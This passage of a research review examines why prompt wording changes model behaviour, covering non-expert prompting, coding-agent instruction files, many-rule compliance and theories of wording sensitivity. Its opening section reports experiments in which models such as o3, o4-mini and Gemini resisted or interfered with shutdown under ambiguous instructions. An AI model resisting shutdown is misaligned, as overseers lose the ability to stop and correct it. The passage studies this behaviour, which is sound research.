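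One possible explanation is that models have developed a tendency to preserve themselves. Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for a simpler one in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model had instructions to finish the problems, and shutting down would prevent that, so it may have been unclear which instruction mattered more. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each of these versions:

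| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The true failure rates could still be above zero. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. The results are therefore compatible with failure rates of up to about 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for o3 and o4-mini.

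Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early. The 7% therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown the other 93% of the time. Palisade counted only successful interference, so the two groups' rates aren't directly comparable.

Palisade had meanwhile tested clearer instructions of its own. One version said that the model "MUST" allow the shutdown, and another added that this should "take priority over literally any other instruction". Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* reports that clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's instructions in their own environment and confirmed that these worked less well than the instructions they had written themselves.

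Most of the versions in the table change what the model is supposed to do, so the rise from 7% to 100% mainly shows that Gemini follows clearer instructions. Comparing the two groups' priority instructions is closer to a test of wording, since both put shutdown first. But Google DeepMind also told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini sometimes stopped acting altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. So some of the improvement may come from explaining how to comply.

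The position of the instruction also seems to matter. A participant in a one-week research project run by BlueDot noted that Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the developer's instructions.

The same participant repeated part of the experiment on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's original instruction, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. It resisted in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. This is useful independent support, but the participant changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the sentence about priority.

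Both groups accept that the conflict with the task explains much of the behaviour, but people disagree about how reassuring that is. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that the worrying part is a model's reasoning that a shutdown would get in the way of its goal. An explicit instruction may override that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every case. One of the researchers replied that instruction-following and an obstacle to one particular task are enough to explain the results, so the results aren't evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

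The researcher is right about what this experiment shows, but the reader's concern is reasonable because real instructions are often ambiguous. Google DeepMind similarly describes the results as a sign of accident risk.

In a stronger test, researchers would first write down what the model should do when its instructions conflict. They could then write, say, five prompts that all express that intention and explain how to comply, and run each 500 times. If the model resisted at a similar rate with all five, for example 10%, the result would be hard to attribute to a badly worded prompt. If the rate ranged from zero to 20%, no single figure would describe the model, and the researchers would need to find out which words caused the difference. They would also need a separate set of prompts that don't state which instruction takes priority, because a model that always obeys a clear instruction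 may behave differently without one.

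## Prompts in real use: ordinary users, long instructions and agents

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in the experiments described so far, and usually kept them short and complete. Ordinary users leave things out and revise as they go. Developers write instruction files hundreds of lines long, and coding agents work under them for many steps. In these settings a prompt's contents seem to matter more than its layout, at least until the prompt gets very long. The evidence about users is weaker than the evidence about agents, because most studies of users can't separate the effect of a prompt from that of the person who wrote it.

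### How non-experts write prompts

"Why Johnny Can't Prompt" (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise design prompts. According to the summary of the evidence in *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), both these people and those who prompted opportunistically were largely inefficient at solving their tasks with a model.

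*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) reports on 16 people seeking help with software. One said of the model, "I think it works same as a search engine." Another typed keywords from the task, struggled to get a relevant response and went through several rounds of clarification. Participants were given written prompt guidelines but called them "not necessary", because they found it faster to revise their own prompts. Two people broke the task down, wrote their prompts as a process and got the output they wanted.

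Watching people work can reveal what they believe about a model, which a log of their messages usually can't. But two successes don't show that breaking the task down helped, because those two people may have understood the software better. Both studies also predate reasoning models, which need less help with planning.

Missing information may be a bigger problem in non-experts' prompts than poor wording. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) reaches this conclusion about beginning students who use language models to write code.

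### A better model and longer prompts

An experiment with image generators does separate the effect of the prompt from that of the person writing it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt. The 1,893 participants in the final sample didn't know which version they had. Each saw a target picture and wrote at least ten prompts to reproduce it, with a bonus for the best fifth. The researchers generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, which removes much of the sampling noise.

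People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on a similarity scale that has a maximum of 1. That is a modest gain, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both generators. The table shows the scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
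|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

If $Q_m(x)$ is the score of prompts $x$ on generator $m$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the two groups' prompts, the total gain splits as follows:

$$Q_3(x_3)-Q_2(x_2) = \underbrace{Q_3(x_2)-Q_2(x_2)}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{Q_3(x_3)-Q_3(x_2)}_{\text{changed prompts}}$$

The first part is 0.0084 and the second 0.0079, so the researchers attribute about half the gain to people changing their prompts. But the split depends on which change is counted first. Changing the prompts while still using DALL-E 2 gains only 0.0020, which would attribute almost 90% of the total gain to the new model. The longer prompts seem to have helped substantially only with a generator that could use the extra detail.

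The estimate for prompts is also imprecise. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or from almost none of the total to most of it.

The extra words seem to have added description, because nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of both groups' prompts. The experiment is therefore mainly about people learning how much information to give. GPT-4's rewriting reduced the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58%, often by adding irrelevant details or subtly changing the meaning. GPT-4 received the prompt but not the target picture, so any detail it added was a guess. Automatic rewriting might work better on a task with no single correct result.

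Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence on how people adapt to a model. However, it covers only one upgrade between two image generators in 2023, and people adapted within a 25-minute period. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with text, where users may be less able to tell how far an answer is from what they wanted.

### Experienced users and successful conversations

AI companies have far larger samples, but they can't randomly assign users to be experienced. In its March report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, type of use and country.

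The comparison within tasks matters because the mix of tasks alone can produce a gap in success rates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, regardless of who is asking. If 70% of experienced users' tasks are easy, compared with 50% of new users' tasks, experienced users will succeed 71% of the time and new users 65%, a six-point gap that has nothing to do with prompting skill.

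Adjusting for the task can't remove differences between users. An accountant who signed up early may know more about what a valuation needs than someone who signed up last week. Anthropic acknowledges that the long-standing group excludes people who found Claude useless and left. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and it might rate a clear, businesslike exchange more highly than a rambling one that gave the user the same help. The 4-point gap is consistent with people learning to write better prompts, but it doesn't measure how much they learned.

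An earlier finding, from the January report by Anthropic (2026) on data from November 2025, is easier to misread. Claude rated anonymised conversations on several measures, including how many years of education a reader would need to understand the user's prompt and how many to understand Claude's answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports a country-level correlation above 0.92 between these two measures, under the heading "Better prompts lead to better answers".

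Years of education measure the difficulty of a text rather than its quality. A chemist who asks a technical question will usually get a technical answer, and a parent who asks for a bedtime story should get a simple one. Country averages also don't show the differences between individuals. The correlation shows that Claude matches the difficulty of its answers to that of the questions, but it isn't evidence that phrasing the same request in a more educated way would get a better answer.

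Anthropic's *AI fluency index* measures how people behave in a conversation. Users who refined their requests showed 2.67 other good habits on average, such as identifying missing context, compared with 1.33 for users who didn't. They were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Part of this gap probably exists because a conversation with refinements has more messages in which a habit can appear. The index doesn't measure whether the answers were better.

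Anthropic could learn more by borrowing the replay design. It could take requests that new and experienced users wrote for the same task, run them all on one model, and have graders mark the answers without knowing which user wrote each request.

Users also write in many languages, and a result on English prompts may not carry over. Yin and colleagues found that rude prompts hurt performance in all three languages they tested, but tone is only one feature of wording.

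### Instructions given piece by piece

People often reveal what they want over several messages. In 2025, Laban and colleagues found that models did worse when given instructions piece by piece than when given them all at once.

Spreading requirements over several messages, instead of giving them all in one, changes more than the wording of the prompt. The model has the same requirements by the last message, but the conversation also contains its own earlier replies, which it wrote before it had all of them. If the model guesses at a missing requirement in its first reply, that guess becomes part of the prompt for the next one. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, planting a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply sharply lowered accuracy on hard problems.

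Missing information is also a common reason for the extra messages. In Calboreanu's log of one person's work, incomplete context was associated with 72% of the rounds of revision. His example is a request for a project status report, which produces a generic template until the user supplies the project plan, last month's report and a description of the audience. A user whose conversation has gone wrong can start again with all the requirements in one message, which takes little effort.

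### Dozens of rules at once

Developers tend to add a rule to the system prompt each time something goes wrong. To find out how many rules a model can follow, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules set the length, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Software checked every rule, so no model judge was involved. The table gives the percentage of essays that obeyed all the rules, from 160 essays in each cell:

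| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The fall to zero is less severe than it looks, because a model can follow most of its instructions and still almost never write a perfect essay. If a model obeys each of $N$ rules with probability $p$, and its failures are independent, it obeys them all with probability $p^N$. With 80 rules and $p = 0.95$, that is under 2%.

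Compliance with individual rules also seems to fall. Sonnet 5's 93.8% on ten rules implies a $p$ of about 0.994, which would give 77% on 40 rules if $p$ stayed the same. The actual figure was 23.8%, which implies a $p$ of about 0.965. One reason may be that any writer would find it harder to fit more required words into an essay of fixed length.

Other researchers had found the same decline. In 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models on 10 to 500 rules to include keywords. Eliav reports that the strongest models held steady up to a threshold and then declined more steeply. Harada and colleagues used up to ten instructions and related success on a whole prompt to success on each instruction.

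Eliav advises developers to redesign a prompt when it reaches about 40 rules. That is sensible if every answer must follow every rule. With 80 rules and 95% compliance, the average answer would break four of them, so choosing which rules to check with software matters more than how to word an additional one.

Eliav also laid out the same rules as Markdown, plain text, continuous prose and a table, and the layout mostly made little difference. No model reliably did better with Markdown, while Qwen 35B complied slightly more with plain text, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. The exception was Gemini, which at 40 rules complied 18.1 points less when the rules were written as prose than as plain text. Many of the failed responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private checking of the rules.

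Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had a larger effect on most models, but the direction varied. With 160 rules, the move raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini. Developers have little basis for guessing which position will work better, but they can easily test both.

### The Book of Veyra

For a second experiment, Eliav built the "Book of Veyra", a reference work on 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated the names and facts at random, so no model could have learned them in training. Eliav put between 34 and 8,779 entries in the prompt, again in four layouts, and asked for facts such as the name of a system's star.

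Up to a nominal 64,000 tokens, all five models answered nearly every question correctly in every layout. Large gaps appeared only when a model was near the limit of what it could take in. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku got 38.3% right with plain text and 82–87% with the other three layouts. At 512,000, Sonnet 5 got 86.7% right with plain text, 81.7% with tables, and 66.7% with both Markdown and prose. So plain text was much the worst choice for one model and the best for another. (The paper's discussion calls tables the worst or joint-worst layout for Sonnet 5 at that length, but its own figures put them second.)

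These percentages come from 20 questions asked three times each. Sonnet 5's 20-point gap amounts to about four questions and could depend a lot on which questions Eliav happened to draw. Haiku's gap amounts to nearly ten questions, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of questions.

The layouts also differ in length. At the largest size, the same facts take about 374,000 tokens in plain text and 512,000 in tables. Its shorter length might explain why plain text suited Sonnet 5, but length doesn't explain why tables, the longest layout, came second.

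Refusals explain some of the rest. In three-quarters of its wrong answers with Markdown at that length, Sonnet 5 said it had insufficient information. When Eliav asked the models to confirm false claims about the entries, Haiku declined to answer 89.6% of the questions at 128,000 tokens and none at 2,000. No model made up an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts that were not in the book. Scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish refusals from invented facts, and a company that searches long documents may prefer a refusal.

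### Do instruction files help coding agents?

A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has finished a task. More than 60,000 public software projects now include a text file for such agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with an overview of the code, the commands for running tests and the project's conventions. The agent reads the file at the start of each session, so it works much like a system prompt written by the project's developers.

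The largest test found that the files made agents more expensive without clearly making them more successful. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 438 real programming tasks with and without a file, and counted a task as solved if the new code passed all the task's tests. Files the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers, available for 138 of the tasks, raised the success rate by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19%.

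None of those changes in success was statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The p-value of 0.21 for the developers' files implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6 points. The developers' files also did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents read and obeyed the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which accounts for much of the added cost. The overviews, which model companies recommend, did not help agents find the relevant files any sooner. Agents can explore the code themselves, so a description of the folders gives them little new information.

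Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seem to contradict this. They ran OpenAI's Codex agent on 124 small code changes, and the median running time was 29% lower with the file than without it. Median output tokens fell by 17% and mean output tokens by 20%. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) cites the 20% figure as a cut in generation costs, but it covers only output tokens, and most of an agent's tokens are input. When Lulla and colleagues counted all tokens, the median rose by about 1%. They checked 50 outputs for obvious failures but didn't test whether the code was correct.

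A smaller study tried to settle the matter with two agents. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code and Codex 15 and 17 tasks respectively and ran each one three times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes to look up when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

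The differences are small, and the study had too few tasks to measure them reliably. Khatri's own simulation found that a study of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and a reliable test for a 10-point effect would need 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were so easy or so hard that an agent always passed or always failed, whatever the prompt contained.

Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different agents, and describes the work by Gloaguen and colleagues as a study of Claude. But three of the four agents in that work ran on OpenAI or Qwen models, and Codex also cost more to run with the files. A simpler explanation is that the two teams used different tasks and files, and measured different things.

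Khatri's most useful evidence comes from inspecting near misses, where an agent's code failed only a few tests. One task needed software that renewed a login before it expired, but the agent wrote software that tried again after a failure. Nothing in the project's file would have prevented that mistake. One file did include a useful warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran all the tests an average of 3.67 times per attempt; with the file in every prompt, it ran them 2.44 times and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from five tasks and could be chance, but it fits the other evidence that a file is worth writing when it contains information the agent can't easily discover.

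All three studies may underestimate the files' value. Gloaguen's and Lulla's teams had a model turn vague requests into detailed task descriptions, so the agents needed less background than they might with an ordinary user's request. Tests also can't show whether the code follows a project's conventions, and getting agents to follow them is one of the main reasons for writing the files.

### One rule, many functions

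McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured directly whether an agent follows a convention. Claude Code worked on a programming task in 1,650 sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. In most sessions, its configuration file included an instruction to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". With the file, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to about 60–68% of functions in the main comparisons, whereas the agent never wrote it without the file.

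The structure of the file had no detectable effect. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line one. Adding a second file that told Claude not to put such comments inside functions made no detectable difference either (64.1% with it and 63.7% without). This is surprising, and may be because the rule was very specific and came with the explanation that an audit system required the comment.

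Moving the rule within a 250-line file is the cleanest test of form here, because every word stays the same. Compliance was 67.7% with the rule near the top and 61.8% with it on the last line. That gap of 5.9 points has a margin of error of 5.9 points either way, so the data are consistent with a true gap of nearly 12 points, although McMillan says they rule out position effects above about 6.

The task mattered much more. Claude complied in 71.3% of functions when it built a new dashboard and in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with each further function lowering the odds of compliance, $p/(1-p)$, by 5.6% on average. At that rate, ten more functions would reduce compliance from 80% to 69%.

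Results varied widely around that average. On one task, compliance did not decline overall. On the dashboard task, compliance in one kind of file fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, while in other files it stayed high. McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs testing on new data. A developer who needs a rule to hold in every function should use software to check it, because neither moving the rule nor shortening the file is likely to bring compliance close to 100%.

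### The software around the model

An agent's results also depend on the software that runs it, which controls what tools the model has, how much of its history it receives and what happens after an error. Khatri notes that Yang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the design of this software, including the order of the tools and the rules for retrying, materially affects performance regardless of the model. Companies now train their models to use the tools in their own software, which can substantially improve the models' coding compared with simpler setups, according to Gloaguen and colleagues.

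An agent's setup includes tools, memory and error handling as well as the prompt. If an agent scores higher in one setup than in another, the scores alone don't show how much of the difference, if any, came from the prompt's wording. To find out, someone would have to change only the instructions and keep the rest of the setup fixed.

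## Why wording matters: theories and studies of mechanism

Researchers have several explanations for why two equivalent prompts can get different answers. The model may infer a different task from each, or respond to superficial features such as the answer words. It may also do better with phrasing that resembles its training text. A more mathematical explanation starts from the distance between the model's internal representations of the two prompts. All of these have some experimental support, mostly from old or small models, but users can't yet use any of them to predict which of two wordings will work better on a particular question.

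### Inferring the task

Training text contains many kinds of document, and a prompt gives clues about which kind it belongs to. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe learning from examples as inference from such clues. In their illustration, the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then stops at "Marie Curie was". Biographies often give a name and then a nationality, so a model that recognises the pattern should answer "Polish". If $\tau$ stands for a possible task, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

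$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, \tau)$$

The formula averages the answer's probability under each task, weighted by how likely that task is given the prompt. Changing the wording can change these weights.

Take the customer who was charged twice and can't log in. Suppose the model considers only two tasks, with Billing and Technical as the only labels. If the task is to file messages by the payment involved, Billing has a probability of 90%. If it is to file them by the fault that needs fixing, Billing has 20%. With "Sort the customer message into one category", let the odds be 3 to 2 in favour of the payment task. The word "assign" might be more typical of text about giving faults to technicians. If replacing "sort" with "assign" favours the fault task by a factor of 2.25, the odds become 2 to 3. (All these numbers are invented.)

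| First word | Weight on payment task | Weight on fault task | Probability of Billing | Answer at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% | Billing |
| Assign | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% | Technical |

The answer flips because the two tasks favour different labels and the weights are close to even. If both tasks favoured Billing, no shift in the weights could change the answer.

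The theory also predicts that wording matters less when the prompt includes examples. Suppose three examples each double the odds of the payment task. The odds become 12 to 1 with "sort" and 16 to 3 with "assign", so the probability of Billing is 85% and 79% respectively, and both wordings now give the same label. Consistent with this, Zhuo and colleagues found that a single worked example noticeably reduced sensitivity to the rest of the prompt.

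Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model with enough examples will give the best possible answer. The difficulty is that a list of examples doesn't look like ordinary text. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each jump adds misleading evidence. For examples of $k$ tokens, the proof requires that for every wrong task $\tau$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

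The left side adds up how well each token distinguishes the right task $\tau^*$ from the wrong one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions. The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the start of each example and the separator before it. Longer examples increase the left side, so they should help.

The researchers tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text generated from five hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models failed to learn from examples if the training text had only one concept, or if the prompt used a concept that was missing from training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, so order effects like GPT-3's can arise without a huge model or messy internet text.

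But the researchers built the artificial text to match their theory, so success on it is weak evidence about real language. An older kind of network, the LSTM, also beat every transformer they tried (transformers are the design behind current language models). The proof covers prompts made of examples, so applying it to "sort" and "assign" is an extrapolation.

Later researchers have argued both for and against the theory. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an analysis that needs fewer assumptions. In that analysis, the error is at most $\log(N)/t$ for a mixture of $N$ components and a prompt of length $t$, so doubling the prompt's length halves the limit.

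*AutoElicit* (2024), however, cites evidence that language models break a rule that Bayesian learners must follow when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner gives Billing a 60% chance now, its possible forecasts after one more example must also average 60%, weighted by how likely it considers each example. Models may therefore choose among tasks roughly as Xie and colleagues describe without following the exact formula.

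### Surface cues

Models can also do well without using the meaning of their instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates of five types:

| Type of template | Text added to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that...?" |
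| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as...?" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Empty | Nothing |

Given the same number of labelled examples, models, including the largest GPT-3, did about as well with the irrelevant templates as with the instructive ones. The misleading templates hurt some models and not others. The choice of answer words mattered much more. With 32 examples, using "no" for sentences that follow and "yes" for those that don't lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, by 22 points.

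Most of these models were fine-tuned on the examples, so they could have worked out the task from the labels, whatever the template contained. Tests without examples better measure whether an instruction's meaning matters, and their results were mixed. The smallest instruction-tuned model did no better with instructive templates than with misleading ones, but T0++, which had the broadest instruction training, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other type.

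Even T0++ scored 78% when the question in the prompt was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ was probably performing a familiar task based on the pair of sentences, regardless of the question.

Newer models do use the content of instructions. In McMillan's experiment, only the instruction file hinted at the "@tracked" comment, so Claude must have relied on the instruction when it added one.

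*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect with worked examples. Replacing the correct labels on the prompt's 16 examples with random ones lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, across 26 datasets. Scores fell further, by 3–16 points in most of the setups tried, when the example inputs came from unrelated text. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5–16 points when models predicted labels in the usual way. Removing the pairing of inputs and labels left the models about as accurate as with no examples, or worse.

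The result is less surprising than it sounds, because a random label is often correct. With two possible labels, about 8 of the 16 examples would still be right. Some of the models also barely beat guessing on many classification datasets, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Labels that were always wrong are a harder test. They lowered GPT-J's classification score by nearly 10 points, although it still did better than with no examples. A model trained to learn from examples kept at least 92% of the benefit it got from them.

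Min and colleagues acknowledge other exceptions. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases. They also report that Kim and colleagues later found that reversing the labels substantially hurt classification performance.

The study used standard tasks, such as judging sentiment, that models could largely do already. In contrast, a model can't have learned in training a company's own rule for filing mixed complaints. Min and colleagues suggest that examples may not work when the model hasn't already learned how a task's inputs relate to its labels. A developer who uses examples to teach an unfamiliar rule has good reason to label them correctly.

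### Distance between prompts inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the model's internal calculations. As a model processes a prompt through its layers, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at the same layer. Let $f(h)$ be the log-probability of a chosen next token, such as the letter of the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates $f(h_1)$ from the value and slope of $f$ at $h_0$:

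$$f(h_1) = f(h_0) + \nabla f(h_0)\cdot \Delta h + R, \qquad \Delta h = h_1-h_0$$

The gradient $\nabla f(h_0)$ shows how fast $f$ changes in each direction, and $R$ is the error from treating $f$ as a straight line. If $R$ is small enough to ignore, the change in log-probability is about

$$\nabla f(h_0)\cdot\Delta h = \|\nabla f(h_0)\|\,\|\Delta h\|\cos\phi$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradient and the shift from one prompt to the other. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which gives the bound (this step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality):

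$$|f(h_1)-f(h_0)| \lesssim \|\nabla f(h_0)\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

The change can therefore be large only if the gradient is steep or the prompts are far apart. Suppose the gradient is (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05, and the prompts are 10 units apart. The bound is then 0.5. If $\Delta h$ is (6, 8), the log-probability changes by the full 0.5. If $\Delta h$ is (8, −6), it doesn't change, because the shift is at right angles to the gradient.

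Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

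The bound itself only weakly supports this, because a high upper limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't show that one occurs, as the second shift in the example illustrates.

The approximation also becomes unreliable over long distances, because $R$ usually grows with the square of the distance. Liu and Chu justify ignoring $R$ by arguing that prompts with similar meanings lie close together, but their own measurements suggest that such prompts don't stay close. Suppose the log-probability is $-h^2/2000$ along some direction and the first prompt is at $h=0$. The gradient there is zero, so the estimated bound is zero, but at a distance of 70 the log-probability has fallen by 2.45, which makes the token about a twelfth as likely. A guaranteed bound would need the steepest gradient anywhere on the line between the two prompts.

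The comparison with the image classifier has another problem. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means they didn't do the same for the language models. If the prompts' vectors grow longer from layer to layer, the distances between them will grow too, even if the angles stay the same.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on the approximation. They overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's at a chosen layer and let the model finish its calculation. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without overwriting. It fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three-quarters. Differences in the hidden state therefore affect the output. Some drop was almost inevitable, though, since copying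 more of one calculation into another should make the results more alike. The experiment also doesn't show why two equivalent prompts produce different states.

Liu and Chu also found that prompts with typos usually moved further than prompts with odd spacing and punctuation, and that paraphrases moved least. Damaged words also did the most harm to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in Brittlebench, so the distance may be a useful warning sign. Liu and Chu report in their main text that reordering tokens moves prompts further than replacing words does, but they report the opposite in an appendix.

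In most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. Part of this is probably a scoring effect, because some of the templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, where a model is less likely to continue with a letter. Hua and colleagues found that log-likelihood scoring exaggerates sensitivity in this way.

### Familiar wording

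A model might also do better with phrasing that resembles its training text. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested this using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $L$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely choices. Gonen and colleagues used perplexity to estimate how familiar a prompt was to a model, because exact matches in the training data were too rare to study. Only 9 of their 108 prompts for one news task appeared in the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta.

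They collected roughly 100 or more prompts for each task, mostly machine-made paraphrases, and checked whether those with lower perplexity scored higher. On the news task, OPT scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The table shows the correlation between perplexity and accuracy, which should be negative if familiar wording helps. It also shows what happened when they used the three prompts with the lowest perplexity instead of the handwritten ones, in percentage points:

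| Task | OPT 175B, correlation | OPT 175B, change in accuracy | Bloom 176B, correlation | Bloom 176B, change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | +6.5 | −0.44 | −12.5 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | +10.2 | −0.59 | +10.0 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −5.7 | −0.35 | +1.0 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −1.1 | −0.48 | +3.6 |
| Grammar | −0.04 | +3.1 | −0.25 | +3.6 |
| Film reviews | +0.14 | +1.4 | −0.08 | +2.5 |
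| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −2.3 | −0.20 | +7.8 |

Most of the correlations are negative, as the theory predicts, but their size varies greatly. Choosing prompts by perplexity produced an average gain of 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom. With only seven tasks, the standard errors of those averages are about 2.0 and 2.7 points, so either gain could be due to chance. This method needs no labelled examples, but it is a poor substitute for testing the prompts.

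Familiarity also can't explain why the best prompt differs between models. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten most familiar prompts (those with the lowest perplexity) for a classification task, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

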